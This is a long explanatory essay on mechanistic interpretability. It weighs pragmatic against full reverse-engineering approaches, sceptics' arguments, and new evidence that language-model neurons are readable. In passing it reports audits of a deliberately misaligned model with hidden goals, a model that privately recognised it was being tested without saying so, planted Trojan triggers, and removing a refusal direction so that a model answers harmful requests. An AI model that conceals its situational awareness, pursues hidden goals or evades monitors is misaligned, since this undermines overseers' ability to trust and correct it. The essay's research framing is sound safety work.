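In 2025 the DeepMind team was pleasantly surprised by how much it could learn from written reasoning, as in the shutdown case, but a year later Anthropic is preparing for that source to become less useful. The two positions are compatible, since researchers following DeepMind's procedure also look inside a model when simpler methods fail. They will have to do so more often if written reasoning becomes less informative. That strengthens the case for interpretability in general, but it supports full reverse-engineering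 only if partial monitors prove too easy to evade.

The other specific reason is the need to investigate incidents. After a model misbehaves, Lindsey wants investigators to find the root cause, including anything in the model's situation that drove the decision, and explain it clearly to the public. Anthropic has put significant effort into such investigations, including one into an incident during the AI Security Institute's cybersecurity testing. An investigator has a specific event to explain, so they don't need to study most of the network.

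### Whether task scores drive out understanding

One critic calls the pragmatic approach a trap. The critic argues that interpretability work can be judged by whether it teaches researchers something real about a model or by whether it improves a chosen measure of safety, and that a method can do either without the other. Pragmatic researchers try to do both, but a rising score is much easier to see than a gain in understanding, so the score gradually becomes the only kind of progress that counts. Interpretability methods are also at a disadvantage when judged by scores, because working with a model's internals takes extra effort that black-box methods avoid. The projects that survive will be those that outperform black-box methods, whether or not they explain anything. The critic would rather have researchers commit to one aim or the other.

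The critic's main example is the natural language autoencoder, which Anthropic researchers introduced in May 2026. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes training one copy of a language model to turn an activation vector into a written description, and another to rebuild the vector from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. It doesn't directly reward faithful or even readable descriptions, though they do become more informative as training goes on. The critic objects that nobody can tell which part of the activation led to which part of the description, and that a safety team could end up monitoring thoughts the first model made up.

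This criticism is fair if the method is meant to explain how a network works. It is less convincing as a criticism of the method's usefulness, because an investigator can use an unreliable description as a lead, provided that someone checks it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that AI agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model did better with this method than agents with other tools. The agents could succeed even without the model's training data, so they didn't depend on the text search that weakened the earlier hidden-goal exercise. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, researchers also used the method to find cases where the model internally represented its situation as a test but didn't say so, and they corroborated these findings with independent methods.

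The DeepMind team anticipated the more general complaint and answered that a proxy task can test understanding itself. One such task is to find a hidden goal, and another is to predict the smallest change to a prompt that will stop a model from deceiving. Researchers can also use a claim about mechanism to predict what will happen when someone alters the network. For example, researchers who thought that a single direction in a model's activations controls its refusals could predict that deleting that direction would make the model answer harmful requests. For work of this kind, the team considers a successful, non-trivial prediction more important than beating rival methods.

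This answers part of the objection. But the team also says most useful contributions to safety are currently about methods, and it considers it crucial to compare those methods with simpler ones. It also has doubts about small models. A researcher who followed the new advice strictly might therefore never have started the modular addition study.

Lindsey's practice gives the critic some further support. According to the DeepMind post, he finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not very helpful during the research, and is wary of focusing on them too much. One project he supervised began with the vague question of what a chatbot's "Assistant" character is. The researchers spent a month or two trying things before they found a direction in the activations that seemed to represent it, and only then turned this into measurable tasks, such as making the model harder to manipulate. The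 DeepMind team accepts that the project might have gone nowhere if it had started with proxy tasks. But the team attributes such successes partly to good judgement and partly to early access to new models, where interesting discoveries are easier to make, and doubts that most researchers can rely on either. The danger the critic describes is therefore much greater when researchers use scores to decide which projects to start than when they use them to check a finding at the end.

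### What both teams leave open

Neither change of course rests on a proof that full reverse-engineering is impossible. The DeepMind team says it can't rule out that more ambitious goals would work with enough time and investment. It wants reverse-engineering to continue as one bet among several, and its advice is about what an additional researcher should do. Its members disagree about how much curiosity-driven work the field needs, and the team finds it hard to tell how many people are really attempting full reverse-engineering. It would welcome a complex method from that research if the method demonstrably worked on an important task, but it would judge the research by such results rather than by how closely an explanation reproduces the network's activations. Gao would accept good scores on strict tests of an explanation as progress in themselves, so the two sides could disagree about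 whether the same result had advanced the field.

Anthropic's team still does basic science. Besides monitoring and investigations, Lindsey lists research on how models think and how they generalize from their training, including new work that describes a model's thinking at different levels of abstraction. Such work could produce general principles without cataloguing every component.

Some of DeepMind's obstacles also depend on the tools available in 2025. If Cammarata is right that researchers can study neurons directly, the reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders matters much less. But components would still compensate for one another, and an agent's decisions would still depend on thousands of steps. Anthropic produced some of the evidence for readable neurons, yet its interpretability team still chose to put nearer-term safety work first.

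## The case that the effort is misplaced

The DeepMind and Anthropic teams have changed direction, but both still expect looking inside models to be worth the effort. Some sceptics would move much of the money and talent to other work. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argue that funders should cut back on the field and plan as if it will fail. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (2023), in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, preferred work on regulation, tests for dangerous abilities, and coordination to slow AI development.

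Sceptics claim that nobody can reverse-engineer a large model, that nobody can do it in time, or that doing it would do little for safety. People often treat these claims as one, but they call for different responses. If the task is impossible, researchers should stop attempting it. If it is only too slow, they could look for ways to speed it up, such as using AI agents. If success would do little for safety, working faster would hardly help.

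### Can a short account be accurate?

The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes. Hendrycks and Hiscott think a useful explanation would ideally fit in a person's short-term memory, which holds about a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte. They doubt that anyone could summarize a model's behaviour that briefly. If someone could, developers probably wouldn't have needed such a large model. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could tell whether an image contains a pedestrian, people would have solved that problem ages ago.

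Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, made an earlier version of this argument with games. Three rules are enough to make a player unbeatable at tic-tac-toe, even though 255,168 different games are possible. Nobody has found anything comparable for Go, where any short list of rules leaves out many others that would considerably improve a player's game. Lillicrap and Kording expect object recognition to be like Go, because it involves many facts that people can't derive from a general principle, such as that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them. A network that performs well has to store a great many of these facts, so a short account of it must leave most of them out. The code that defines and trains such a network can take fewer than 100 lines, and Lillicrap and Kording recommend studying the learning process instead.

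In *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, Suzuki and Wang (2026) prove that if a system performs a complex enough task well, no explanation of it can be both short and completely faithful. They conclude that researchers should explain only the parts that matter for a given purpose.

It is hard to know which parts those are. Hendrycks and Hiscott point out that a summary keeps the common patterns and loses the unusual cases, which is often where the risks arise. Charlie Steiner, who writes about AI alignment, adds that the lost material is more than a list of separate facts. He describes networks as leaky, with many weak connections between parts that all contribute to performance. A few large flows of information account for much of that performance, smaller adjustments to them add a little, and still smaller ones refine those adjustments.

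Steiner gives the example of an image network in which researchers can explain how curves are detected, and might hope to work up from there to fur, noses and finally the difference between dogs and cats. He predicts that the resulting diagram would look plausible but omit some of the routes by which information travels, so an experiment based on it, such as swapping the network's perception of dogs and cats, would work only unreliably. People could therefore catch the most obvious bad behaviour in a powerful AI system but could promise nothing about the rest. Steiner still thinks such a system could be checked. He thinks developers should start with good general arguments for why a design is safe, then use interpretability to check the details those arguments depend on.

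### Understanding a large system piece by piece

The limit of one paragraph applies only if a single person has to grasp the whole explanation at once. Programmers understand large programs without doing this, by reading one function at a time and trusting that the others work as described.

In a comment on Segerie's post, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated how long a complete account of a model might be. He assumed that human concepts could make the description at most about a thousand times shorter than the model. For a model with a trillion weights, that leaves at least 100 million words, or 200,000 pages. At 250 words a minute, one person would need a little over three years of full-time work to read it. That is far too much for a person to hold in mind, but an organisation could use it as long as each page makes sense without most of the others.

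Greenblatt thought the field was very far from producing such an account. He wanted researchers to be able to pick a part of a model at random and explain 90% of what training had put into it. The well-known work on curve detectors recovered about half of the detectors' effect on the network's performance. He thought this was probably well under 10% by his measure, because the last gains in performance take by far the most training.

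Lucius Bushnaq, then an interpretability researcher at Apollo Research, defended the goal in a public debate with Segerie in September 2023. He agreed that most published interpretability work was very bad, and thought the modular addition study was about the only convincing success. But he blamed researchers' choice of which parts of a network to study. Someone who recorded every transistor in a laptop could not work out which ones belong to the web browser, because the same transistors serve every program. If they first translated the record into program code, they would find several programs that hardly affect one another, each made of functions that a person can understand separately. Bushnaq expected networks to have a similar hidden organisation.

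Bushnaq's reason was that networks work on inputs they have never seen. A polynomial with as many adjustable numbers as GPT-3 (175 billion) could fit its training text and still do terribly on anything new, because it would be little more than a lookup table. GPT-3 copes with new text, so he inferred that it must contain something simpler than its weights suggest. The mathematics of learning offers an explanation, which is that many different settings of a network's weights produce the same behaviour. If the best settings form a line instead of a single point, the network is as simple as one with one fewer weight, or two fewer if they form a plane. Trained networks seem to have a lot of this freedom to vary their weights.

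Segerie objected that a chess program may simply have memorised its endgames, as strong human players do, and that there may be no short description of them. Bushnaq answered that memorised facts are the easy part, because researchers can treat them as a database and concentrate on how the network decides what to look up. This also answers much of the argument about balloons, since a safety researcher doesn't need to read every fact a model has memorised. Segerie called the case one of the best he had heard, but noted that it didn't show that people could understand the shorter description.

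He was right about that gap. Bushnaq himself called it a leap of faith to expect the simple description to look like an algorithm with steps. The argument also doesn't show how much simpler the description would be, and removing 99% of a trillion numbers would still leave 10 billion.

In a 2023 interview with Daniel Filan, Stephen Casper, then a doctoral student at MIT, gave a reason to doubt that people could read even a simple pattern in a network. He described an experiment in which researchers subtly changed images so that a network misidentified them, then labelled each image with the network's wrong answer. Nearly all the labels looked wrong to people. Yet a new network trained on these images did fairly well on ordinary ones, so the changes contained real information that people don't naturally notice. Filan suggested that such patterns might be like a strange regularity in mathematics,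 which makes sense once someone finds the proof. Casper thought this possible if people were willing to describe networks in unfamiliar terms.

Neural networks are better compared to organisms than to programs, which programmers write to be readable. Christopher Potts of Stanford observes in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that biologists study systems much harder than neural networks, which people built and can inspect completely, and that biologists do not seem discouraged. Organisms did not evolve to be easy to understand, yet biologists have explained much about them one part at a time. But drug developers still have to test new medicines on people, because knowing many of the parts does not let them rule out side effects. Research on the parts of neural networks could likewise be very productive without ever providing the assurance that supporters of full reverse-engineering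 want.

### A disappointing record and a short deadline

Hendrycks and Hiscott support their theoretical argument with a list of methods that caused excitement and then disappointed people:

- Feature visualisation, from 2015, produces images that strongly activate a neuron. The clearest pictures were often hand-picked, and many neurons turned out to be polysemantic.
- Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove a decision. A 2020 paper found that the maps hardly changed when researchers set some of the network's layers to random values.
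- In 2023 DeepMind researchers spent months finding the parts of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-weight language model, that handled one task. Those parts did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.
- Sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

They judge the returns to be "roughly nonexistent". The list is somewhat unfair to full reverse-engineering, because saliency maps were never meant to describe a network's computation. The Chinchilla study is stronger evidence for their view, because it took a long time and explained little. According to a 2026 overview on the blog Astral Codex Ten, attempts to put feature-finding methods to practical use did generally fail to beat simpler methods, but the field is starting to feel exciting again. A poor record is evidence that success will come late, but only weak evidence that it will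 never come. Even Lillicrap and Kording allow that people may eventually understand a trained network, since many things that seemed impossible have proved possible.

Casper was more interested in how researchers would know that they were making progress. He told Filan that people had been making similar promises for interpretability since about 2017, without any remarkable advance in basic understanding. He wanted more of the field to work on practical engineering tasks, partly because very powerful AI might arrive soon and partly because such tasks show more clearly whether a tool works. One such task is finding a Trojan, a hidden trigger that someone has planted in a network to make it misbehave. The person who planted it knows the answer, so researchers can check a tool's result against it instead of judging whether an explanation sounds right.

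Elsewhere Casper complained that researchers kept choosing tasks, such as modular addition, for which a person could easily guess the algorithm. People use neural networks for problems they don't know how to program, so dangerous failures are unlikely to have such simple mechanisms. He still praised the modular addition study as unusually thorough and wanted exploratory work to continue as a smaller share of the total.

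Many interpretability researchers have since accepted much of this. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues acknowledge growing concern that the field has had little practical impact, and propose judging its results by whether they help people outside the field make concrete decisions. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind took a middle position in a reply to Segerie. He liked practical tasks even where another method currently works better, because researchers who have misunderstood a model will fail at them.

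### Starting from large-scale patterns

Hendrycks and Hiscott still want researchers to look inside models, but to start at a higher level, as meteorologists do when they study weather systems instead of individual molecules. They prefer representation engineering, which Hendrycks helped to develop. Researchers look for patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to something like honesty, and then strengthen or weaken them, as steering vectors do. Hendrycks and Hiscott report that this approach has made models more honest and harder to attack, and has removed dangerous knowledge from them. They also note that models often behave much the same after losing entire layers, which they take as a sign that the overall organisation matters more than any single component. They argue that even Amodei's comparison with an MRI supports their approach, because a scan shows which regions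 of a brain are active but can't follow a thought from neuron to neuron.

The comparison with weather has a weakness that Lillicrap and Kording identified in a similar comparison. Temperature summarises a gas well because its molecules are interchangeable and quickly lose any trace of their past. Brain cells may each be different and keep the effects of a lifetime's learning, and a trained network's neurons are more like brain cells than gas molecules. Large-scale patterns also leave out unusual cases, as short explanations of circuits do. Hendrycks and Hiscott's strongest objection to mechanistic interpretability therefore applies to their own alternative whenever someone uses it to show that a model is safe. It applies less when someone only wants to improve a model's behaviour, because they can measure the improvement directly. In practice, Hendrycks and Hiscott's proposal is close to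 what the DeepMind team now does.

### Would success make AI safer?

Segerie doubted that full reverse-engineering was feasible, but he spent much of his post arguing that it would achieve little even if it were. One plan was to list all of a model's features and check for dangerous ones. He objected that features are not dangerous in themselves. A feature that responds to guns could belong to a model whose goal is to shoot someone or to one that warns people about weapons. Dangerous abilities such as hacking combine many ordinary parts, just as a harmful substance consists of ordinary atoms. Bushnaq did not expect to find a "lying" component either. He wanted to learn how networks represent goals, so that researchers could finally test theories about giving AI systems safe goals.

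Segerie also argued that complete understanding would leave many dangers in place. Physicists know exactly how nuclear weapons work, and the world has still come close to nuclear war by accident. This example shows that understanding isn't enough, though it still helps, since engineers rely on it to prevent accidental explosions. More generally, Segerie argued that some AI disasters would come from competition between companies or from misuse, which no explanation of a network would prevent. Shah replied that this objection counts equally against most other research on building aligned models. Segerie had already acknowledged this, and his broader aim was to slow AI development until people were ready for it.

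Another objection is that people working on interpretability could do more useful safety work. In June 2023, 14 of the 16 final projects on ARENA, a training course for AI safety researchers, were on interpretability. An organiser answered that the projects were meant to teach engineering skills, not to produce safety research. Segerie thought the newcomers would do more good elsewhere, and that other methods could do practically anything interpretability could do, and do it better. For example, he expected that the first AI systems capable of planning a catastrophe would have to write out their reasoning, which people could read. Relying on written reasoning looks weaker now that, as Lindsey reports, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps.

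Around the end of 2024, Segerie reassessed the claims in his post. He thought he had probably been wrong that interpretability would do harm by making AI more capable, and he admitted undervaluing the benefits of scientific understanding. Sparse autoencoders had also worked better than he expected. But he saw little progress on reverse-engineering itself, and still could not name a mechanistic technique that beat ordinary methods at a realistic task outside interpretability. In August 2025 Potts, a supporter of the field, could not point to a safety success either. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' 2026 experiment with natural language autoencoders produced the kind of result Segerie wanted, although the method describes a model's activations without explaining how the model computes them.

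### The questions that divide the three views

People who want to understand whole networks, people who would settle for part and people who would spend the effort elsewhere disagree mainly about five things:

- Do networks contain parts that people can read? Full reverse-engineering needs nearly all of a network to be readable. Partial approaches need only some of it to be, while Steiner expects the unreadable remainder to spoil any guarantee.
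- How fast does the cost grow with the size of the model? If it grows faster than the models do, researchers will fall further behind each year, however good their methods are.
- How much human labour does the work take, and how much of it can AI do? People could hardly write and check 200,000 pages about every new model. AI agents might, if there is a reliable way to test what they write.
- Can many research groups share the work? They can if the parts of a network are as separate as Bushnaq hopes. If networks leak as much as Steiner thinks, each group's results will depend on what the others find.
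- How much would the knowledge help with alignment? Segerie's case survives even if the answers to the other four questions are encouraging, because a cheap and complete explanation is still worth little to someone who cannot use it to make a model safer.

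## Do networks contain parts that people can read?

If people can understand a new model's neurons, researchers can start explaining the model as soon as its weights are available. Otherwise, they must first train a second model, such as a sparse autoencoder, to separate the first model's activations into parts that people can understand. They have to pay for this extra training, accept any errors the second model introduces, and repeat the process for each new release.

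In 2023 most of the field thought the second model was necessary. Work published in 2026 has made that much less certain.

### Why researchers gave up on neurons

Early researchers tried to read neurons one at a time, much as some neuroscientists treat the single cell as the basic unit of the nervous system. But Sharkey and colleagues recount that researchers have found polysemantic neurons, which respond to unrelated things, in both artificial networks and brains. In the best-known example, a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

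Language models looked less readable in two results from 2023 that Cammarata recalls. Anthropic researchers rated the neurons of a small one-layer model on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

These figures measure how well the people and tools of 2023 could read neurons, but not why the neurons were hard to read. The usual explanation was superposition, but *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists three other ways in which a neuron can respond to unrelated things. In the simplest, a network stores two features in two neurons, and each feature uses both neurons. Feature A raises both, giving the pattern (1, 1), and feature B raises one and lowers the other, giving (1, −1).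 Each neuron responds to both features and so looks polysemantic. This isn't superposition, though, because the network has as many neurons as features and the two patterns are at right angles (1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0). A researcher could separate the features by rotating the axes. The other two possibilities are that the network represents a feature by something other than a direction, or that it builds its representations without using separate features at all.

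### A second look at the image model

Cammarata helped write the paper that made InceptionV1's odd neurons famous, and now thinks that weak tools and an outdated design misled him and his co-authors. 高 (2026), a Chinese technology journalist, describes how the tools went wrong in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*. To see what a neuron detects, researchers had a program adjust an artificial image until it activated the neuron as strongly as possible. Because the training photographs included many cats and dogs, the program took shortcuts, adding whiskers and fur to the images for neurons that detect something else.

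Cammarata's team restricted the program to patterns of activation that real photographs produce. The team also looked at what drives each neuron negative, which earlier work had largely ignored. The cat-and-car neuron then appeared to detect V shapes. Pointed fox faces, flames and the spray from a fireboat all activate it, while balls, wheels and round faces push it in the negative direction.

The original example of superposition in a circuit also has a new explanation. Olah and Cammarata had found a car feature that seemed to spread into a group of unrelated dog neurons, as if the network were storing it there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses that combination. According to 高, the supposed dog neurons detect symmetrical objects that face the camera, and the network uses this information to recognise both cars and dogs. Cammarata knows of no other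 published circuit that seems to spread a feature across unrelated neurons and recover it later.

A label such as "V shape" fits many photographs, so it deserves some of the suspicion that the old label should have received. Retraining the model gives better evidence. Cammarata kept InceptionV1's size and training data but added later architectural improvements designed to help deep layers learn. Almost none of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret in the original, but 99–100% were in the new version. If a shortage of neurons had made the original hard to interpret, the new version should have been hard to interpret too. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. In the smaller ones, a single neuron responds to many kinds of car, while in the larger ones, several neurons each detect a particular kind.

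In a harsher experiment, the team cut one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. If networks respond to a shortage of neurons by packing unrelated things together, each of the ten should have responded to a mix of unrelated things. The team reported that all ten were readable but detected broader categories. For example, one neuron for curves and rings replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles.

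This counts against the idea that crowding always produces arbitrary mixtures. It is weaker evidence against superposition in general, because superposition works best for features that rarely occur together, and curves and circles are common in photographs. Text is a harder test because a language model has to represent a huge number of things, only a few of which appear in any one passage.

### Reading neurons in language models

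Neurons in recent language models are slightly more complicated than the ReLU neurons described earlier. The network computes two numbers for each neuron and multiplies them to get the neuron's activation, which can be positive or negative. One of the numbers acts as a gate, keeping the activation near zero when the gate is near zero. The neuron multiplies a fixed vector by its activation and adds the result to the residual stream, so a negative activation subtracts the vector that a positive one adds. Positive and negative activations can have quite different functions, which is why Cammarata counts these two poles of a neuron separately.

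Cammarata reports that about 90% of poles have a single main job, based on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model. About 7% do two related jobs, and he doesn't yet understand the other 2–4%. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of weights.

Tigges and colleagues, who work with Cammarata at Goodfire, tested a related model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, more formally. Each of its layers contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. When the researchers removed the weakest 92.2% of the chosen experts' neuron activations for every token, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. So most of the neurons' influence comes from a small number of strong activations, which are also the ones people can describe most precisely.

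They then sorted each neuron's activations by circuit, meaning which earlier parts of the network drove the neuron and which later parts used its output. They call each group a mode. Most neurons had either one mode or one that mattered far more than the others. Neurons with several important modes had few enough to describe. They acknowledge that some neurons really are polysemantic.

A tidy description is still only a hypothesis, so Tigges and colleagues tested the descriptions in three ways:

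- **Predicting when the neuron activates.** An AI judge read a description and decided whether the neuron would activate in a given passage. It was right 95% of the time when the researchers mixed in random text. Random text makes this fairly easy. A judge who knows that a neuron responds to Colorado can rule out most passages at a glance, but might not know whether the neuron also responds to Utah.
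- **Standing in for the neuron.** The researchers deleted a neuron, which made the model's predictions worse. The judge then used the description to guess the neuron's activation at each token, in passages where it is strongly active, and the researchers put the guesses in place of the real values. This repaired 73% of the damage that it was possible to repair.
- **Writing text to activate it.** An AI model used the description to write passages that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

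The 73% result is the most informative, because nobody could imitate a neuron token by token from a vague description. It also shows how much the descriptions still miss. The figure is for one neuron at a time, and errors could build up if researchers replaced thousands at once, which they would need to do to test an explanation of the whole network.

### Evidence from outside Goodfire

Goodfire's business is interpretability, so it helps that other groups have reached compatible results with different methods. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked whether researchers need sparse autoencoders to find small circuits. Their task required Llama-3.1-8B to match a verb to its subject, as in "the athlete that the managers like does" rather than "do". They used 300 pairs of sentences to score how much each neuron affected the model's choice,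 kept the highest-scoring neurons as the circuit, and tested it on 40 other pairs.

To test a circuit C, they replaced every neuron outside it with that neuron's average activation. Let m be the model's preference for the right verb over the wrong one. Then

faithfulness = (m with only C working − m with nothing working) ÷ (m for the full model − m with nothing working)

A perfect circuit scores 1. A second test reverses this by disabling C and leaving everything else intact. A perfect circuit scores 0 on that test, because the rest of the network can't do the task without it. A circuit of about 200 neurons came close to perfect on both tests, and it was as compact as the circuits built from sparse autoencoder features.

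Earlier studies had found neurons much worse than autoencoder features, and Arora and colleagues attribute the difference partly to where those studies measured. An MLP applies its simple function to each neuron separately, which makes the individual neuron a natural unit. The second matrix then mixes all the neurons into one output vector, whose entries are not natural units in this sense. The earlier studies had measured that output. Measuring the neurons before they were mixed made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better method of scoring neurons eliminated the rest of the difference.

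A small circuit is not necessarily readable, and verb agreement is a narrow task. Arora and colleagues therefore repeated the example in which a model works out the capital of the state containing a given city. They found small sets of neurons for separate steps, such as getting from the city to its state, and altering these neurons changed the model's answer.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines what neurons contribute to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active both in text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in text about the Gospel writer John. In both cases it makes the model more likely to write "John", although it would look polysemantic from its inputs alone. An automatic description of what activates the neuron never mentions the name. In the sampled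 cases, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

Their results also depend on the J-lens, a tool that translates a vector inside the model into the words it makes more likely later on. It averages the vector's effects over many positions in many texts. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some positions add so much noise that they corrupt the average, and built an improved version that mostly discards them. This is a reason to treat the 1% figure as approximate. Because the lens translates vectors into words, it may also miss a second contribution that no word expresses well. Shone and Dunlap's experiments in which they switched neurons off don't have this weakness.

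Together these studies make a good case that researchers can often work with neurons directly in open-weight models, but their percentages measure different things. Cammarata counts neuron poles with one main job, while Shone and Dunlap count occasions on which a neuron does two unrelated things at once. A neuron could therefore pass Shone and Dunlap's test every time and still do different jobs on different occasions.

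### What counts as one job

Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% depends on which activations people count. One neuron in Qwen3-32B responds strongly to Donald Trump and weakly to his associates and to MAGA hats. Another responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Someone who counts only strong activations will find one job in each neuron, but may find several if they include weak ones. In the small samples he has examined more closely, Cammarata estimates that nearer to 97% of strong activations are not arbitrary mixtures. Automatic tools can also find too many jobs in a neuron. One tool reported that the Titanic neuron had unrelated jobs because it examined only the preceding text, while the neuron often activates when the next word is "boat".

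Cammarata thinks the exact score matters little and the important question is why different things share a neuron. He describes a neuron as growing like a tree, with each new branch close to an old one. In one example, a neuron first responds to yellow rapeseed flowers, then spreads to other yellow things and to round ones, then to dogs in fields of flowers, and eventually to broccoli.

That history would help someone trying to understand how the network learned. It is less helpful to someone monitoring a model, who sees the neuron activate and still needs to know whether a dog or a vegetable caused it. The modes that Tigges and colleagues identify are more useful for this, since they can use the surrounding circuit to tell which role the neuron has at that moment.

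A determined reader may also find a theme in anything. Earlier experiments produced plausible descriptions even for arbitrarily chosen directions, so a successful prediction is stronger evidence than a convincing label. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous group inneratom-ai (2026) plans to test the 90% figure with its own labelling study.

The group has already examined the 92.2% figure. Besides the experts that the router picks, the Goodfire team's model has a shared expert that processes every token, and the team left it untouched. Once the group included the shared expert, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, not 7.8%. When the group ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12% of them to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss. Models without experts needed more, between 21.5% and 37.9% in the Gemma 3 family. Larger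 models needed a smaller share but more neurons per token.

Experts may also make neurons look more selective than they are, because each expert's neurons process only the tokens that the router sends them. In two models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with an ordinary clustering algorithm instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. The group had not yet run this check on the model that Goodfire tested, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token comes in. Neurons do the sparse work that Tigges and colleagues describe, but the most striking number was measured in a setting that favours this finding.

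Nobody outside the leading companies can check whether these findings hold for their best models, because the designs are secret. testingthewaters thinks at least some of the work probably transfers. Cammarata is more confident, and says that better models tend to be easier to interpret. He is confident partly because older image models, newer ones and transformers have all turned out to be readable, but all three are public designs.

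For safety, the choice of text may matter more than the choice of model. testingthewaters wants to see the methods tried on gibberish, patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, and prompts written to bypass a model's safeguards. A neuron's rare second function is most likely to appear in text like this. Tigges and colleagues found a Colorado neuron with a rare function for tornadoes, which is harmless, but a dangerous function could be just as rare.

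### Overlap between the layers

A network could have readable neurons and still use superposition elsewhere. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that something like superposition occurs in the residual stream but not in the neurons. The residual stream needs much more compression. Llama-3.1-8B's published dimensions imply about 459,000 neurons, which can pass information between layers only through vectors of 4,096 numbers. A space of that size can hold only 4,096 directions that are exactly at right angles to each other, but vastly more that are almost at right angles, and a network can use the extra ones if it tolerates a little interference.

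Linsefors expects that if the neurons also overlapped their features, the interference would add up to too much noise. A network could spend some capacity correcting the errors, but that is probably not worthwhile. She also cites results from a Goodfire method that splits a network's weights into components. The method found fewer active MLP components than neurons, whereas a network that packed extra features into its neurons should have more.

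This would reconcile much of the disagreement. Cammarata could be right that researchers should read neurons directly, while researchers who want to know what a model represents between layers would still need a tool for separating overlapping directions. But Linsefors's case rests mainly on reasoning from small models, and some researchers still split neurons. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, do this with little computation, using only the weights and without running the model on any text. They compare a neuron's weights with every token in the model's vocabulary. A neuron with one clear meaning matches a few tokens very strongly and the rest hardly at all, so their method rotates the weights to make this pattern as pronounced as possible. If a few minutes of computation can separate the functions of the neurons that remain mixed,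 those neurons are a smaller obstacle than people feared in 2023.

### The trouble with learned dictionaries

Sparse autoencoders were supposed to make all this unnecessary, but they have problems of their own, the most obvious being that they leave information out. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time into a single layer of a language model usually made it only about as good at predicting text as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Tracing a circuit through several layers requires several autoencoders, which could make the predictions even worse.

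Bushnaq suggested that many people had missed this because papers reported the loss on an ordinary scale. An increase in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0, since the last improvements in training take the most computing power. Leo Gao basically agreed. Neel Nanda thought the conversion into computing power was hard to do accurately, and guessed that autoencoders could be useful anyway. The same reasoning applies to the neuron studies. Removing 92.2% of the experts' activations raises the loss by only 2.9%, but the damage would probably look larger as a share of the computing power that went into training.

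The dictionary's features also depend on its design. Arora and colleagues mention two ways this happens. In feature splitting, a larger dictionary divides one feature into several narrower ones, so a feature for dogs might become separate features for spaniels and terriers. Nothing in the network indicates which dictionary is the right size. In feature absorption, a specific feature takes over part of a general one. A feature for words that begin with S might fail to activate on "snake" because the snake feature already covers it. A researcher who used the general feature as a detector would then miss some of these words without knowing why. Training also changes the model, so anyone who wants to follow it during training has to keep updating the dictionary, whereas the neurons are there from the start.

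Dictionaries may not even make the parts more specific. 高 reports that when Cammarata compared the autoencoder's features with the original neurons, the features responded to a range of things several times broader.

Dictionaries rest on the assumption that a direction stands for one concept and that moving further along it means more of that concept. Hewitt (2026) questions this assumption in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. He trained a single steering vector that had four different effects on a language model, depending on how strongly he applied it. At one strength it made the model's answers negative in tone, and at other strengths it changed them in unrelated ways. He also made two vectors that each worked well for one task, but their sum steered the model towards an unrelated third task.

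One could object that Hewitt found these vectors by searching for them, and that a model may never produce anything like them in normal use. He replies that nobody has a good definition of a natural direction, and that there is no more reason to call vectors from autoencoders natural than to call his natural. He accepts that some directions may behave as the hypothesis predicts. His experiments show that the hypothesis can fail, but not how often it does in practice.

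The result also raises a concern about neurons, because a neuron adds a fixed vector at varying strengths too. A researcher who interprets that vector at one strength could be wrong about what it means at others. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning when they move it to most other layers. That is reassuring, but the experiment doesn't test different strengths. Working with neurons still has the substantial advantage of avoiding the reconstruction error, though dictionaries remain useful where there are no neurons to read.

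### From readable parts to a readable whole

One such place is the attention layers, and most of the new evidence concerns only the MLPs. A model needs attention to relate the words in a sentence to each other, yet Sharkey and colleagues report that single attention heads are no easier to interpret than single neurons. Even a map of which words a head attends to can be misleading. In *Tracing Feature Circuits*, nuppal (2026) tried to convert all of GPT-2 into readable features and needed three kinds of dictionary for each layer: one for the MLP, one for the choice of which words to attend to, and one for the information that attention then moves. Someone who studies neurons directly will still need something like the last two, or a better way of reading attention.

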